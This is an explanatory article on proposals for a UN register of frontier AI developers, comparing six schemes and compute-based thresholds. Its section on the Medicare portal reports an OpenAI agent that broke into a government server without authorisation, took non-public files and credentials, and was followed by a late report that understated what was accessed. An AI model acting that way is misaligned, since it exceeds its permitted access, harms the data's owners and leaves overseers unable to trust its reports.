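# Proposals for a UN register of frontier AI researchers, laboratories and companies

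## What is a register of frontier AI work, and what problem would it solve?

A register of frontier AI work is an official, regularly updated list of the organisations that build the most capable AI systems, with a few facts about each. Several writers and expert groups have proposed an international one, usually under the United Nations. Some versions would also name individual researchers. The UN has no such register yet.

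Registers differ in how much power they give their keepers. A register of births records events that nobody had to authorise, whereas a doctor who comes off the medical register may no longer practise. An *identification-only register* is like the register of births, in that its keeper records and publishes facts but cannot approve, refuse or stop the work.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building them. A general-purpose system can draft a contract, write software and answer a question about chemistry. A program that only reads X-rays is not frontier AI, however good it is. The organisations that train frontier systems are called frontier developers, and there are far fewer of them than firms that only use the systems.

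Newer models keep overtaking the best ones, so a law that only named today's frontier models would go out of date. Drafters instead look for something they can measure, and a common choice is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A threshold is the level of compute, revenue or another measure above which a duty to register applies.

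Take an invented company, Pellworm Labs, which has 300 staff and plans to run 10,000 specialised chips for 100 days to train one model. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the run comes to

10,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × 8,640,000 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Pellworm's engineers can do this sum before training starts, whereas nobody can test what a model can do until it exists. That is much of the appeal of using compute as a measure, though it is a rough one. Better training methods can produce a more capable model from the same number of operations, and a finished model can also do better by computing for longer when it answers, which the training total leaves out.

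### One laboratory under five arrangements

Under an identification-only register with a threshold below that figure, Pellworm would file a form giving its legal name, its country, the person responsible and a contact who can be reached by telephone. It could then train its model, and would correct the entry when any of these details changed. The register would still be identification-only if the law imposed a fine for failing to file, provided the training itself stayed lawful.

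A licence is permission that Pellworm must apply for and receive before it may lawfully begin the training. The authority can attach conditions or refuse. The difference between a register and a licence becomes small if Pellworm may not start until its entry appears in the register, because a keeper who can delay the entry can in effect refuse it.

Pellworm has no obligations to an observatory. The observatory's staff read the company's papers and press releases, estimate its computing power from outside, and report on developments in the field, with or without naming Pellworm. Inspectors, however, have a right to come in and compare what Pellworm declared with its chip purchases, electricity bills and computer logs. Checking a declaration against independent evidence is called verification, and an identification-only register need not include it.

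A register of models lists products instead of producers. Pellworm would file once for each model it released. If it spent two years training models only for its own use, it would not appear in a register of released models.

### What governments know at present

Governments know mainly what developers choose to disclose about frontier AI work, according to the July 2026 preliminary report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). The General Assembly established the Panel in August 2025. The UN says the Panel's 40 scientists and experts serve in a personal capacity, independently of any government, company or institution. Their findings go to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting where governments, technology companies, academics and civil society discuss how to regulate AI (Global Issues, *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic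 harm’*, 2026). The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and meets next in New York in May 2027.

The Panel argues that only developers can see inside their systems, and that they also largely design the methods for evaluating them. Some laws compel disclosure, but government experts still receive mainly the test data that companies choose to share. Medicines and aircraft are independently assessed, but frontier AI has no standardised equivalent, so assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". The Panel adds that companies decide for themselves what level of risk would make them hold a model back, with no outside verification, and that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model. Even US regulators were having to negotiate with Google, xAI and Microsoft for access to models before release, according to eWeek's *UN Scientists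 Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*.

The Panel cites one source for the passage on goodwill, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose first-named author, Yoshua Bengio, also co-chairs the Panel. The passage is therefore better read as adopting an existing expert judgement than as a second, independent finding. The adoption still matters somewhat, because the Panel includes American, Chinese and Russian members and was in broad agreement, though not on every line.

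The complaint concerns test data, which a list of names would not contain. A register could fill a smaller gap by recording who is doing the work, where, and who is responsible for it. The size of that gap is open to argument, because the Panel says only a handful of actors have trained frontier models, and most of them are in the newspapers every week. An official list would add newcomers and companies that keep quiet about their work, and it would name a responsible person for each of the well-known developers.

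### The Medicare portal, June to September 2026

An incident in Australia gives some idea of how useful that is. Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, has a statistics portal that provides aggregate figures to researchers. In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, got into non-public files on the portal. An AI agent is a program that pursues a task over many steps with little human direction. The fullest account is the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November.

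OpenAI had set the agent to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent failed to access another health agency's non-public data and turned to the Medicare portal. There it found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password, and nobody noticed. In July other OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and the company began reviewing what it described as billions of earlier training and evaluation runs. By 12 August its security team had a record of the Medicare incident.

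At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tip-offs from the public. Staff found the message in a daily check almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, told the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's digital intelligence agency) that afternoon, and took the portal offline at six. The Prime Minister's office and the national AI Safety Institute heard about it on 19 September.

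From the breach to that last date is 92 days, and they divide unevenly.

So far as the documents show, neither OpenAI nor the Australian government knew about the intrusion during the 54 days up to 12 August, so a directory of contacts would not have helped them in that period. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government's investigation would also examine why its own systems had missed the intrusion. A register of released models would have helped even less, because the agent ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release, according to its statement in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026).

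The 29 days between 12 August and 10 September are harder to excuse, because OpenAI had the incident on record and did not pass it on. It has since apologised for its response, but nothing in the published record suggests that it spent those weeks trying to find out whom to contact. A legal deadline is the obvious remedy, and Australia has begun to move towards one. A government review recommended in November that officials "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) noted that the recommendation creates no duty and sets no start date. Ministers also plan a regulator with power to penalise companies that do not "rapidly" report cyber incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown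 after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

That leaves the nine days after the email, when named contacts could have helped. A message to a duty officer at the Signals Directorate would not have sat in a public inbox for a day and a half, and the Directorate might have known on 10 September instead of five and a half days later. But a list of laboratories would not have achieved this, because OpenAI needed the Australian government's number. The register would also have to help companies reach governments, by listing a national contact point for each country. This would be the government office that sends declarations on to the UN, and it could also take urgent calls.

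A register seems likely to have saved only a little time in the other direction. The Directorate first reached OpenAI through the company's Australian team on 16 September, and the next day it helped arrange a call with the security team in San Francisco for five days later. An entry with that team's direct line might have brought the call forward, although Services Australia was already in repeated discussions with the company by the 19th. Some of the nine days were spent on work that a directory would not have shortened, such as checking that the vulnerability was real. The four-day delay between the Signals Directorate and the AI Safety Institute was within one government. When a minister's aide asked on 19 September whether anyone had brought in the Institute, the agency's security chief said no one had.

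So a two-way register could have saved at most nine of the 92 days, probably fewer, and all of them long after the agent had left. It would not have made the message accurate either, so the right official would only have received the wrong assurance sooner. The email of 10 September reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, and a briefing prepared for the responsible minister on 18 September repeated this. OpenAI's later public statement, as reported by IT-Online, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved.

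One case proves little, and this one is unkind to the idea in a particular way: every official in Canberra knew who OpenAI was. If the agent had belonged to Pellworm Labs, a ministry on the other side of the world might have lost days finding out whether the company existed and who spoke for it. (It would first have had to connect the traffic on its server with Pellworm, and a register does not do that.)

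### Four claimed uses

Knowing whom to call is the most modest benefit claimed for a register and the closest to the Medicare case. For this purpose, the register needs only names and contact details. The difficulty is keeping them current, because an outdated phone number is worse than none during an emergency.

A register could also identify the organisations that later rules would cover, which would require only a little more information. Each entry would need the organisation's name and the reason for its inclusion, for instance that it trained a model above the threshold. Australia's planned regulator can hardly penalise a company for failing to report unless it knows that the rules cover that company, and the same would hold for any international reporting duty. A less coercive use would be to identify whom to invite to international discussions. The Scientific Panel describes the present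 meeting places for developers, governments and scientists as "thematic, partial and ad hoc" and mentions a UN platform as one promising option. Whoever convened it would need to know which organisations to invite.

Counting a register's entries would be a misleading way to measure concentration, meaning how far frontier work sits in a few companies and countries. By the Panel's figures, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China 35 and those in the rest of the world 13, which puts the American share at about 55 per cent. The American share of computing power across the 500 largest known clusters of AI machines was 75 per cent. The two figures measure different things, but anyone who went by the count of models alone would think the field a good deal more evenly spread than its hardware is. A register of names would mislead even more, since Pellworm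 and a company with a hundred times its chips would each count as one entry. To measure concentration, the register's keeper would need figures for computing power, and also details of ownership, because two entries may have the same parent company. A register could still add to the Panel's figures, which cover only known clusters, because a duty to declare could bring in some that outside researchers have not found.

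Early warning is the most ambitious claim made for a register, and the one a list of names would support least. Governments would learn something if a developer in an unexpected country appeared on the register, but otherwise a warning depends on what a developer is about to train, how large the run is, the test results and what has already gone wrong. The Panel says governments now get this information largely at the developers' discretion. It also cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months, so an entry that a company updates once a year could be two or three doublings out of date. To give early warning, the register's keeper would need filings before each large run and staff able to check them, which is a good part of an inspection agency's job.

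## Who has proposed an international register, and what did each propose?

At least six proposals published between 2013 and 2025 would have an international body keep track of AI laboratories, companies or training runs. None is a complete design for an identification-only register. Most were motivated by concern about catastrophe, which a list of names does little to prevent, so they add powers to inspect, approve or stop the work, or at least leave room for them.

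### Laboratories that file with an international body

Grant Wilson's *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law* (2013), the earliest of the six, proposed a single treaty for bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI. Wilson thought that only bioengineering posed an immediate danger of global catastrophe, and that AI would become dangerous later. He still wanted one treaty for all three, partly because he expected the technologies to merge. He thought the treaty had to be global because research banned in member countries could move to a country that hadn't joined. His example was Richard Seed, an American physicist who threatened to go to Mexico or Japan to clone a human if the United States banned cloning.

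Wilson modelled his register on American food law. Under a 2002 act against bioterrorism, a plant that makes or stores food for the American market must register with the Food and Drug Administration, announce certain shipments and open its records to inspectors. Similarly, a laboratory doing sufficiently dangerous research would register its facilities with an international authority, notify it of certain regulated activities it carried out or planned, and show inspectors its records. Wilson was firm that such laboratories should have to register, but slightly more tentative about the duties to an international authority, which he wrote they "could" have.

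A body of scientists, lawyers, officials and representatives of civil society would decide what level of danger met the threshold. Pellworm Labs could therefore not apply the threshold to itself before it began, as it could with one based on training compute.

The same body could also impose permits, laboratory safety rules and outright bans, although the treaty's member states could vote to overrule it. If it found "reasonable grounds for concern" about a technology, the developers might have to rebut them before continuing. Wilson also wanted each state to limit the number of high-risk laboratories to what its regulators could effectively oversee. Under such a limit, a new laboratory would need permission to open, so his register would in practice form part of a licensing system.

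Wilson's treaty would also require individual scientists to train in the risks of their own field and follow a code of conduct that covered their colleagues' and supervisors' behaviour as well as their own. To enforce the code, he suggested national bodies like the American state bar associations, which every practising lawyer must join. Such a body needs a membership roll, so each country would probably have a list of its scientists in these fields. Wilson did not ask for those names to go to the international register.

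Wilson saw the UN's money and political weight as reasons to house the treaty there, but also considered the World Health Organization. In *How to Create an International Treaty for Emerging Technologies*, an article from the same year, Wilson and Baum (2013) reviewed the candidates and found problems with most of them. The General Assembly is the usual source of global treaties, but only member states and certain UN bodies can put an item on its agenda. Wilson and Baum tentatively favoured a new international body that would begin by studying the technologies and might later draft a treaty.

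Rajesh Chidambaram (2017), in *Towards an unanimous international regulatory body for responsible use of Artificial Intelligence*, proposed something closer to a register of the whole field. Every AI research laboratory and company would register online with a new UN body and disclose its facilities, research members and research objectives. The proposal sets no threshold, so both Pellworm and a two-person start-up would have to register.

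Chidambaram conceded that most of this information was already on the internet, but he hoped that people filling in the form would have "a second thought over ethical considerations", and he thought registration would deter some illegal work. After a crime, the records might also help investigators trace how information had moved. He offered no evidence that registration would deter anyone, and it seems unlikely to. A company that has raised the money, hired the staff and rented the chips will seldom reconsider because it has to fill in a form, and one that plans something illegal will leave it out of its stated objectives.

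Chidambaram would also have required a laboratory to tell the UN body before anyone else when a new method surpassed human intelligence. Independent teams there would examine the benefits and risks, and the laboratory could announce the result or release its code only if they approved. The rule covered both artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across a broad range of tasks, and narrow AI, which does one kind of task. Taken literally, it would apply to a program that read X-rays better than radiologists, and the laboratory would have to tell the UN before submitting a paper to a medical journal. Chidambaram acknowledged that the rule might look like slowing technology down but thought it was worthwhile.

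The body he proposed would therefore restrict research at other stages as well as at publication. It could ask a laboratory for access to make further inquiries. If attempts to control a superintelligence failed, nobody could try to build another until the body had approved a solution. Registration may also have needed its consent, because he wanted the process to be online to allow "fast paced approvals" and wanted officials to scrutinise each organisation's motives.

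It is unclear whether Chidambaram's proposal would be binding. He wrote that laboratories "should" register, but left open the choice between formal treaties and soft law, meaning guidelines and codes without legal force. He also thought any single nation could easily overturn strong UN rules. He wanted UN agencies such as the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO to lead the body's creation, and an AI tax to fund it.

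### A watchdog for AGI programmes

In *Beyond MAD?*, Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy (2018) proposed two main remedies for a race between states and companies to build the first AGI. They preferred that countries build the world's only AGI together through a special UN agency, much as several had cooperated on the International Space Station. In case the world was not ready to cooperate that closely, they also proposed a global watchdog agency to track the progress of AGI programmes funded by states or companies. They thought programmes run by rogue groups would be harder, though not impossible, to monitor.

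The watchdog would gather most of its information itself, using the cybersecurity systems and intelligence services of the participating states. The proposal described no form for laboratories to fill in and no list of facts to declare. The watchdog's charter would be a treaty ratified by all UN members, and it would have jurisdiction in every country. It could intercept unlawful attempts to develop AGI, and could terminate or freeze a programme without asking anyone's permission.

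Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy thought the watchdog less likely to come about than the joint project. They argued that it is perhaps easier to bring people together to build something than to set up a group that tells everybody else what not to do. This somewhat understates the difficulty of the joint project. If it is to produce the world's only AGI, somebody still has to stop all the others, and they wanted a treaty for that purpose too. Their argument applies strongly to the power to freeze a programme but hardly at all to keeping track of one, so a body that only recorded who was doing the work would avoid most of the objection.

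In their paper, Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy also cite a finding that counts against a register. In a game-theoretic model of an AI race by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, the danger rose when teams knew more about one another's work. The intuition is that a team that can see a rival close behind has more reason to skip its safety checks. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy reply that this would apply only if nations were seeking strategic dominance or advantage, but elsewhere in the paper they expect several states to do so.

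How much the result matters depends on what the entries contain. A rival would learn little from knowing that Pellworm exists and has 300 staff, but a good deal from the date and size of the company's next training run. But a government would need those same facts for early warning. The register's keeper could pass them to governments in confidence and publish only the names, though this would help only if those governments were not competing themselves.

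### Registering training runs

Later proposals focused on training runs rather than laboratories. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Ho, Barnhart and colleagues outlined four possible international bodies. One, the Advanced AI Governance Organization, would set safety standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance. Three of the eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind and two had ties to OpenAI, both companies that any register would list.

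They ranked the options for monitoring by intrusiveness and gave existing proposals for registering training runs as an example of the least intrusive kind. In that kind, participants report on their own compliance, as countries do under the Paris Agreement on climate change. In the middle of the range, the organisation checks whether each country has adopted suitable rules and sometimes whether it enforces them, roughly as international bodies for aviation, shipping and the control of money laundering already do. In the most intrusive kind, inspectors look for large data centres and visit them, partly on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities.

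Ho and colleagues mention registration only in a few words in parentheses, so their paper gives little support for a detailed scheme. The thing registered is also different, since a developer would file for each run. This would tell the register's keeper the timing and perhaps the scale of the work. Because the filing is meant to show compliance with a standard, it would have to cover how the run was conducted as well as who conducted it. Ho and colleagues also list audits and the issuing of certificates and licences as monitoring functions.

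Ho and colleagues did not settle whether filing would be compulsory. To persuade states to join, they suggested offering access to advanced AI or computing resources, or refusing imports of AI from countries that the organisation had not certified. They did not give the UN a particular role, and left open whether existing bodies or new ones should do the work. They did say that more intrusive monitoring may make agreement harder to reach. That is about the best argument in any of the six proposals for limiting a register to identification, although they did not draw that conclusion.

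Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, names the Pope and the UN Secretary-General among the prominent supporters who raised the idea of an "IAEA for AI" in 2023, but complains that nobody offered a substantive design at the time. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy had recommended studying the IAEA's history five years earlier. Belfield's own proposal, an International AI Agency, is the most detailed of the six schemes.

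Haydn Belfield's 2024 proposal starts with national regulation, which he wanted governments to build on. Under the regulation he described, developers tell their own government before they begin a frontier training run, report their large data centres and security measures, and share the results of safety tests. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would then exchange what they had learned. In his example, one institute tells another that a certain company intends to start training on 1 September. The international agency would grow out of this cooperation, so its knowledge of developers would come largely from what they had filed with their own governments.

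The usual threshold in these national regimes was 10²⁶ FLOP. Pellworm's planned run, at about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is roughly a third of that, so the company would not have to notify anyone. Excluding runs this small was intentional. Belfield wanted the threshold to rise over time and thought governance could concentrate on five to ten of the largest companies in the world.

The agency would set standards, spread the benefits of AI, and monitor firms and their computing clusters. It would first check that companies had published the documents they had promised. Later it might use remote cryptographic checks, which can show whether a chip is busy without revealing what it is computing. It would inspect data centres last, if at all. Belfield pointed out that the IAEA took thirteen years from its founding to agree its own model for inspections.

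Belfield contrasted this with another 2023 proposal, by Robert Trager and colleagues, for an International AI Organisation that would certify jurisdictions. The difference matters for a register because a body that certifies jurisdictions could work from a list of countries and their laws, without ever holding a list of companies. Belfield saw the two designs as points on a spectrum.

His agency would formally only set standards and report on compliance, and would not itself halt a training run. National regulators might one day refuse approval for one. International pressure would come from a companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would keep a registry of advanced AI chips and would not export them in large quantities to countries that fell short of the agency's standards. A country could not rely on a stockpile for long, because new chips overtake old ones within a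 few years. An adverse finding by the agency could therefore shut a country's companies out of frontier work.

Critics of the nuclear comparison say that AI is software, which nobody can count and guard like uranium. Belfield replied that this is true of a finished model but not of training, which needs enormous amounts of equipment and electricity. He projected that the largest training run of 2030 would draw five gigawatts. He accepted that his proposals would be much less useful if more compute stopped producing better models, if developers learned to spread training over many sites, or if better algorithms cut the need for compute. The same developments would weaken any register with a compute threshold.

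The UN has almost no part in the agency. Belfield expected it to develop from the network of safety institutes and the AI summits that governments have held since 2023, and to consist of American allies without China. His reasons for leaving China out were general antagonism between the US and China, Chinese objections to American controls on chip exports, and fear of Chinese espionage. Such an agency would exclude the country that produced about a third of the notable AI models of 2025, by the UN Scientific Panel's count.

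### The Global AGI Observatory

In May 2025 the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly (UNCPGA), a group with closer ties to the UN, took up the idea. The Council dates from 1992 and consists of all the Assembly's former presidents (dw2, 2025, *Governance of the transition to AGI*). It convened a panel of nine experts under Jerome Glenn, the head of the Millennium Project, a futures research organisation. The members included Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Chinese scholar Lan Xue. In its report, the panel argues that AI progress could speed up further, partly because companies increasingly use their most powerful models for AI research (UNCPGA, 2025).

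The panel wanted the General Assembly to hold a special session on AGI and to consider a Global AGI Observatory as one of its items. Glenn writes in *AGI Governance and the United Nations* that the observatory would track progress in research and development relevant to AGI and give member states early warnings on AI security. He does not say in this summary who would supply the information, or whether anyone would have to. The observatory might keep a list of laboratories, but it could also track progress by measuring what AI systems can do. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, set out to do this with a set of capability indicators in June 2025.

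The Observatory's scope would depend on what counts as AGI. A year later, in slides for the Council titled *Artificial General Intelligence*, Glenn (2026) divides AGI into three stages, from systems that equal people at diverse cognitive tasks to a transition beyond human control. He notes that some people think the earliest stage has already arrived. This would not help an official decide whether Pellworm's work was "AGI-relevant", and the official might reasonably answer yes for every developer of general-purpose AI.

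Going by Glenn's summary, the Observatory would have no power to stop research. The panel also recommended an international system to certify AGI as secure and trustworthy, a UN framework convention, and a feasibility study for a UN agency on AGI. Glenn has also urged people to write to their parliamentary leaders about national licensing systems for AGI. Governments that dislike licences could still support an observatory, but they would be joining a campaign whose chairman wants both an observatory and licensing.

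Nine experts wrote the report for a council of former office-holders, though Oneindia's *UN Flags Risks Of Advancing Human-Like AI, Calls For Urgent Action* presented it as a warning from the United Nations. The panel submitted the report to the Assembly's president, according to The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025), but it would normally need a government to get an item on the Assembly's agenda. The Council needed a government even to circulate its own statement of April 2025. A Slovak diplomat asked the Secretary-General to distribute UNCPGA's *Bratislava Declaration of the Council of Presidents* (2025) as an Assembly document.

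A year after the panel reported, Glenn's slides still listed for discussion a request by member states for the special session and a resolution to set up a "Committee of the Willing", which would prepare the feasibility study for a UN agency. Meanwhile, José Villalobos, a member of the panel, was leading work on a draft UN treaty at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk.

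Glenn also reproduces remarks by Bengio about the UN's own Scientific Panel. According to Bengio, the panel had no working group on AGI, and its members were much more worried about present harms, inequality and the concentration of power. He said that ordinary academics, as well as members with ties to industry, resisted discussing anything more hypothetical. If he is right, the panel's members might be more likely to support a register of who controls frontier AI than an observatory that watches for AGI.

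### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Who registers | What they disclose | Compulsory? | Powers of the body | The UN's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, 2013 | Laboratories above a threshold of danger | Facilities, notice of regulated activities, records on inspection | Yes, under a treaty | Inspections, permits and bans | One possible host |
| Chidambaram, 2017 | Every AI laboratory and company | Facilities, research members, objectives; results that surpass human intelligence | Unclear: treaty or soft law | Inquiries; approval before publication of some results | Host, with UN agencies leading its creation |
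| Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy, 2018 | Nobody; the watchdog tracks state and corporate AGI programmes | No declarations described | Binding treaty, but no duty to file described | Can intercept, freeze or terminate programmes | UN members ratify the treaty |
| Ho and colleagues, 2023 | Developers, for each training run, in the lightest version | Compliance with safety standards | Left open | Standards; possibly audits, certificates and inspections | Left open |
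| Belfield, 2024 | Developers of the largest models, with their own governments | Planned runs, data centres, security measures, test results | Yes, under national law | Standards, monitoring, later inspections; its findings affect chip exports | Almost none |
| Global AGI Observatory, 2025 (Glenn) | Not stated in the chair's summary | Not stated in the chair's summary | No duty mentioned | Tracking and early warning | The General Assembly would discuss and agree it |

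All six proposals combine tracking AI work with some means of restricting it, or leave room for one, but they differ in who would hold that power. In the proposals by Wilson, Chidambaram, and Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy, the body that tracks laboratories can also stop them or hold back their results. Belfield leaves the power to stop them with national regulators and chip exporters, and the 2025 panel lists certification separately from its Observatory. A register meant only for identification needs that separation, but Belfield's use of chip exports shows that separation alone may not be enough.

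The proposals also draw on nuclear precedents. Chidambaram used the Non-Proliferation Treaty as one of his models, and the four later proposals all refer to the IAEA. *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence*, a Club of Rome article on the panel's work, argues that shared fear of an arms race produced agreements during the Cold War and should do so again. The nuclear comparison may help explain why so few of the proposals stop at a list, since a nuclear agency that listed power stations without inspecting them would provide little reassurance.

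The agreement among the later proposals is weaker evidence than it looks because they involved some of the same people. Bengio signed the paper by Ho and colleagues, sat on the panel that recommended the Observatory, and now co-chairs the Scientific Panel.

The proposals agree much less on what should trigger an entry. The suggested triggers are danger, AGI, large training runs, and any AI work, whatever its size. The proposals hardly mention individual researchers, apart from Wilson's national professional bodies and the "research members" on Chidambaram's form.

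Chidambaram's form is also the closest of the six proposals to an identification-only register. Without the approvals, inquiries and review of results, it would be a list of laboratories with their facilities, staff and aims. He never proposed that reduced version, and it would still lack a threshold. Neither he nor Wilson said how often a laboratory would have to update its entry.

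## Which companies, laboratories and researchers would be listed?

Depending on the test for inclusion, a register could have fewer than ten entries or more than seventy. Belfield wanted governance to concentrate on the five to ten companies that could afford the largest training runs. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum's *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* counted 72 projects that were trying to build AGI, some of them apparently one person's hobby. The figures are four years apart, but most of the difference comes from the definitions, since the survey included even small groups if they were visibly working towards AGI by any method.

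*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a working group at the governor's request, suggests judging a threshold by when the quantity it uses becomes known, how hard that quantity is to measure and whether outsiders can check it. Outside checks matter because if companies alone decide whether a rule covers them, they may decide that it doesn't, as happened in New York under an earlier AI policy.

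| Test | Whom it catches | Whom it misses | How fast it dates | Is Pellworm Labs listed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute above a fixed figure | Developers of the largest models | Developers of small but capable models | Fast | Yes at 10²⁵ FLOP, no at 10²⁶ |
| Measured capability | Anyone whose model passes the tests, however cheap it was | Anyone who doesn't run the tests | Fast, as models outgrow the tests | Unknown until the model exists |
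| AI research spending above $1 billion a year | Large developers, even if they release nothing | Capable developers with small budgets | Probably more slowly | No |
| Revenue | Large companies, including some that hardly use AI | Laboratories with nothing to sell yet | Slowly | Not while it has no product |
| Ownership of a large computing cluster | Cloud providers, the biggest developers, state computing centres | Developers that rent | Fairly fast, as chips improve | Not if it rents its chips |
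| Stated aim of building AGI | Anyone who announces it | Anyone who keeps quiet or uses another word | With changes in vocabulary | Only if it says so |

### Estimating a model's training compute

The usual estimate for a language model needs only two numbers:

compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the parameter, for a total of about six.

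Suppose that Pellworm's model has 400 billion parameters and trains on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Pellworm's 10,000 chips would take 104 days to do this computation. The total is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations but below the 10²⁶ used in President Biden's 2023 executive order, so Pellworm would be listed only under the EU's threshold.

Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those active parameters. If 40 billion of Pellworm's 400 billion parameters were active, the total would be 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below both thresholds. Outsiders often don't know how many parameters are active, so they could not check Pellworm's total from the model's advertised size.

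*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposed national registers of models with several alternative triggers for registration, in case one failed. A developer would register a model that used 10²⁶ FLOP, was trained on 10¹⁴ tokens or had 10¹² active parameters. Pellworm's model is below all three thresholds. The compute threshold drops to 10²³ FLOP for a model trained mainly on data from a high-risk field, such as biological sequences or cyberattacks, or one that demonstrably makes dangerous work in such a field easier. Pellworm might therefore have to register, but only after someone had tested its model.

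### Why training compute is a weaker guide than it was

*Regulating the AI Frontier*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, gives the case for a compute test. For a given type of model, compute correlates strongly with capability, and it is fairly simple to define and verify. A high threshold also exempts small developers, because the largest training runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

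The correlation was most useful when nearly all the computing went into pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) write in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that when compute thresholds first appeared, the standard view was that pre-training took about 99 per cent of the computing. By mid-2025 industry observers put the later stages of training at 10 to 20 per cent and expected that share to rise. The main reason was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers.

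Whether later training is counted hardly affects Pellworm's place on the list. If later training made up 20 per cent of the total, counting it would raise the figure from 3.6 to 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is still between the two thresholds. But a company with a pre-training run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP would cross the lower threshold if later training made up 15 per cent of its total, so the counting rule would determine some developers' place on the list.

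Rules for counting the computing used to train a model are hard to write. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the computing that produced artificial training data, or the part of a failed training run that engineers had to repeat. A model that kept learning from its users would raise a harder question, because nobody could say when its training had ended. They worry that American states would answer such questions differently. The UN's 193 member states might do the same.

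Some methods add a lot of capability for little training compute, and a better counting rule would not solve this larger problem. In early 2025, OpenAI's small o3-mini matched its full-sized o1, released a few months earlier, in mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o3-mini probably used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, though OpenAI had not published the figure.

The o1 model also did better on many tasks when it computed for longer before answering, and none of that computing counts towards training. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite a 2024 talk in which Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, likened the gain to a 100,000-fold improvement in efficiency. He was describing his own employer's product, but even if he exaggerated a hundredfold, the gain would still be 1,000-fold, which is the ratio between thresholds of 10²³ and 10²⁶.

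More efficient algorithms have a similar effect. If they halved the compute needed for a given result every year, a competitor could match Pellworm's model in two years with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and stay off a list that included Pellworm. *The California Report* also describes distillation, in which developers train a small model on the answers of a large one. The small model gains some of the large model's ability, and it is unclear how much of the large model's compute should count towards the small one's total.

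A fixed threshold also catches more and more models that are no longer near the frontier. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, reported about 30 public models above 10²⁵ FLOP in April 2025 and two above 10²⁶. Assuming that computing for AI would grow about fourfold a year, their median forecasts for the end of 2028 were 165 models above 10²⁵ (90 per cent range 103 to 306) and 81 above 10²⁶ (45 to 148). Two months earlier, Caputo (2025) had described mounting evidence that the era of ever larger pre-training runs was ending. If so, the list would grow more slowly than Kumar and Manning forecast, but it would also miss more of what governments want to know about.

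Kumar and Manning counted models. A register of developers would be shorter, because one developer can have several models above the threshold. If each developer had five, 165 models would mean 33 entries, which a small office could manage.

They also tested a moving threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest run so far. It catches a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with a range of 6 to 35. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, points out that EU law already has an element of this, since it defines high-impact capabilities by reference to the most advanced models. But Pellworm would have to know the size of the world's largest run before it could tell whether to register, and the developer of that run might not have published it. The register's keeper could announce a figure each year. It should probably also keep a company on the list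 after the threshold rises above the company's model, since the company still has the model and someone may still need to call.

*The California Report* concludes that training compute, if lawmakers use it at all, may work best as an easy-to-apply first filter. This limitation is serious for a law that imposes safety duties but less so for an identification-only register. A company listed by mistake only has to fill in a form, so the register's keeper can set the compute threshold low and accept some unnecessary entries.

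### Spending, clusters and capability

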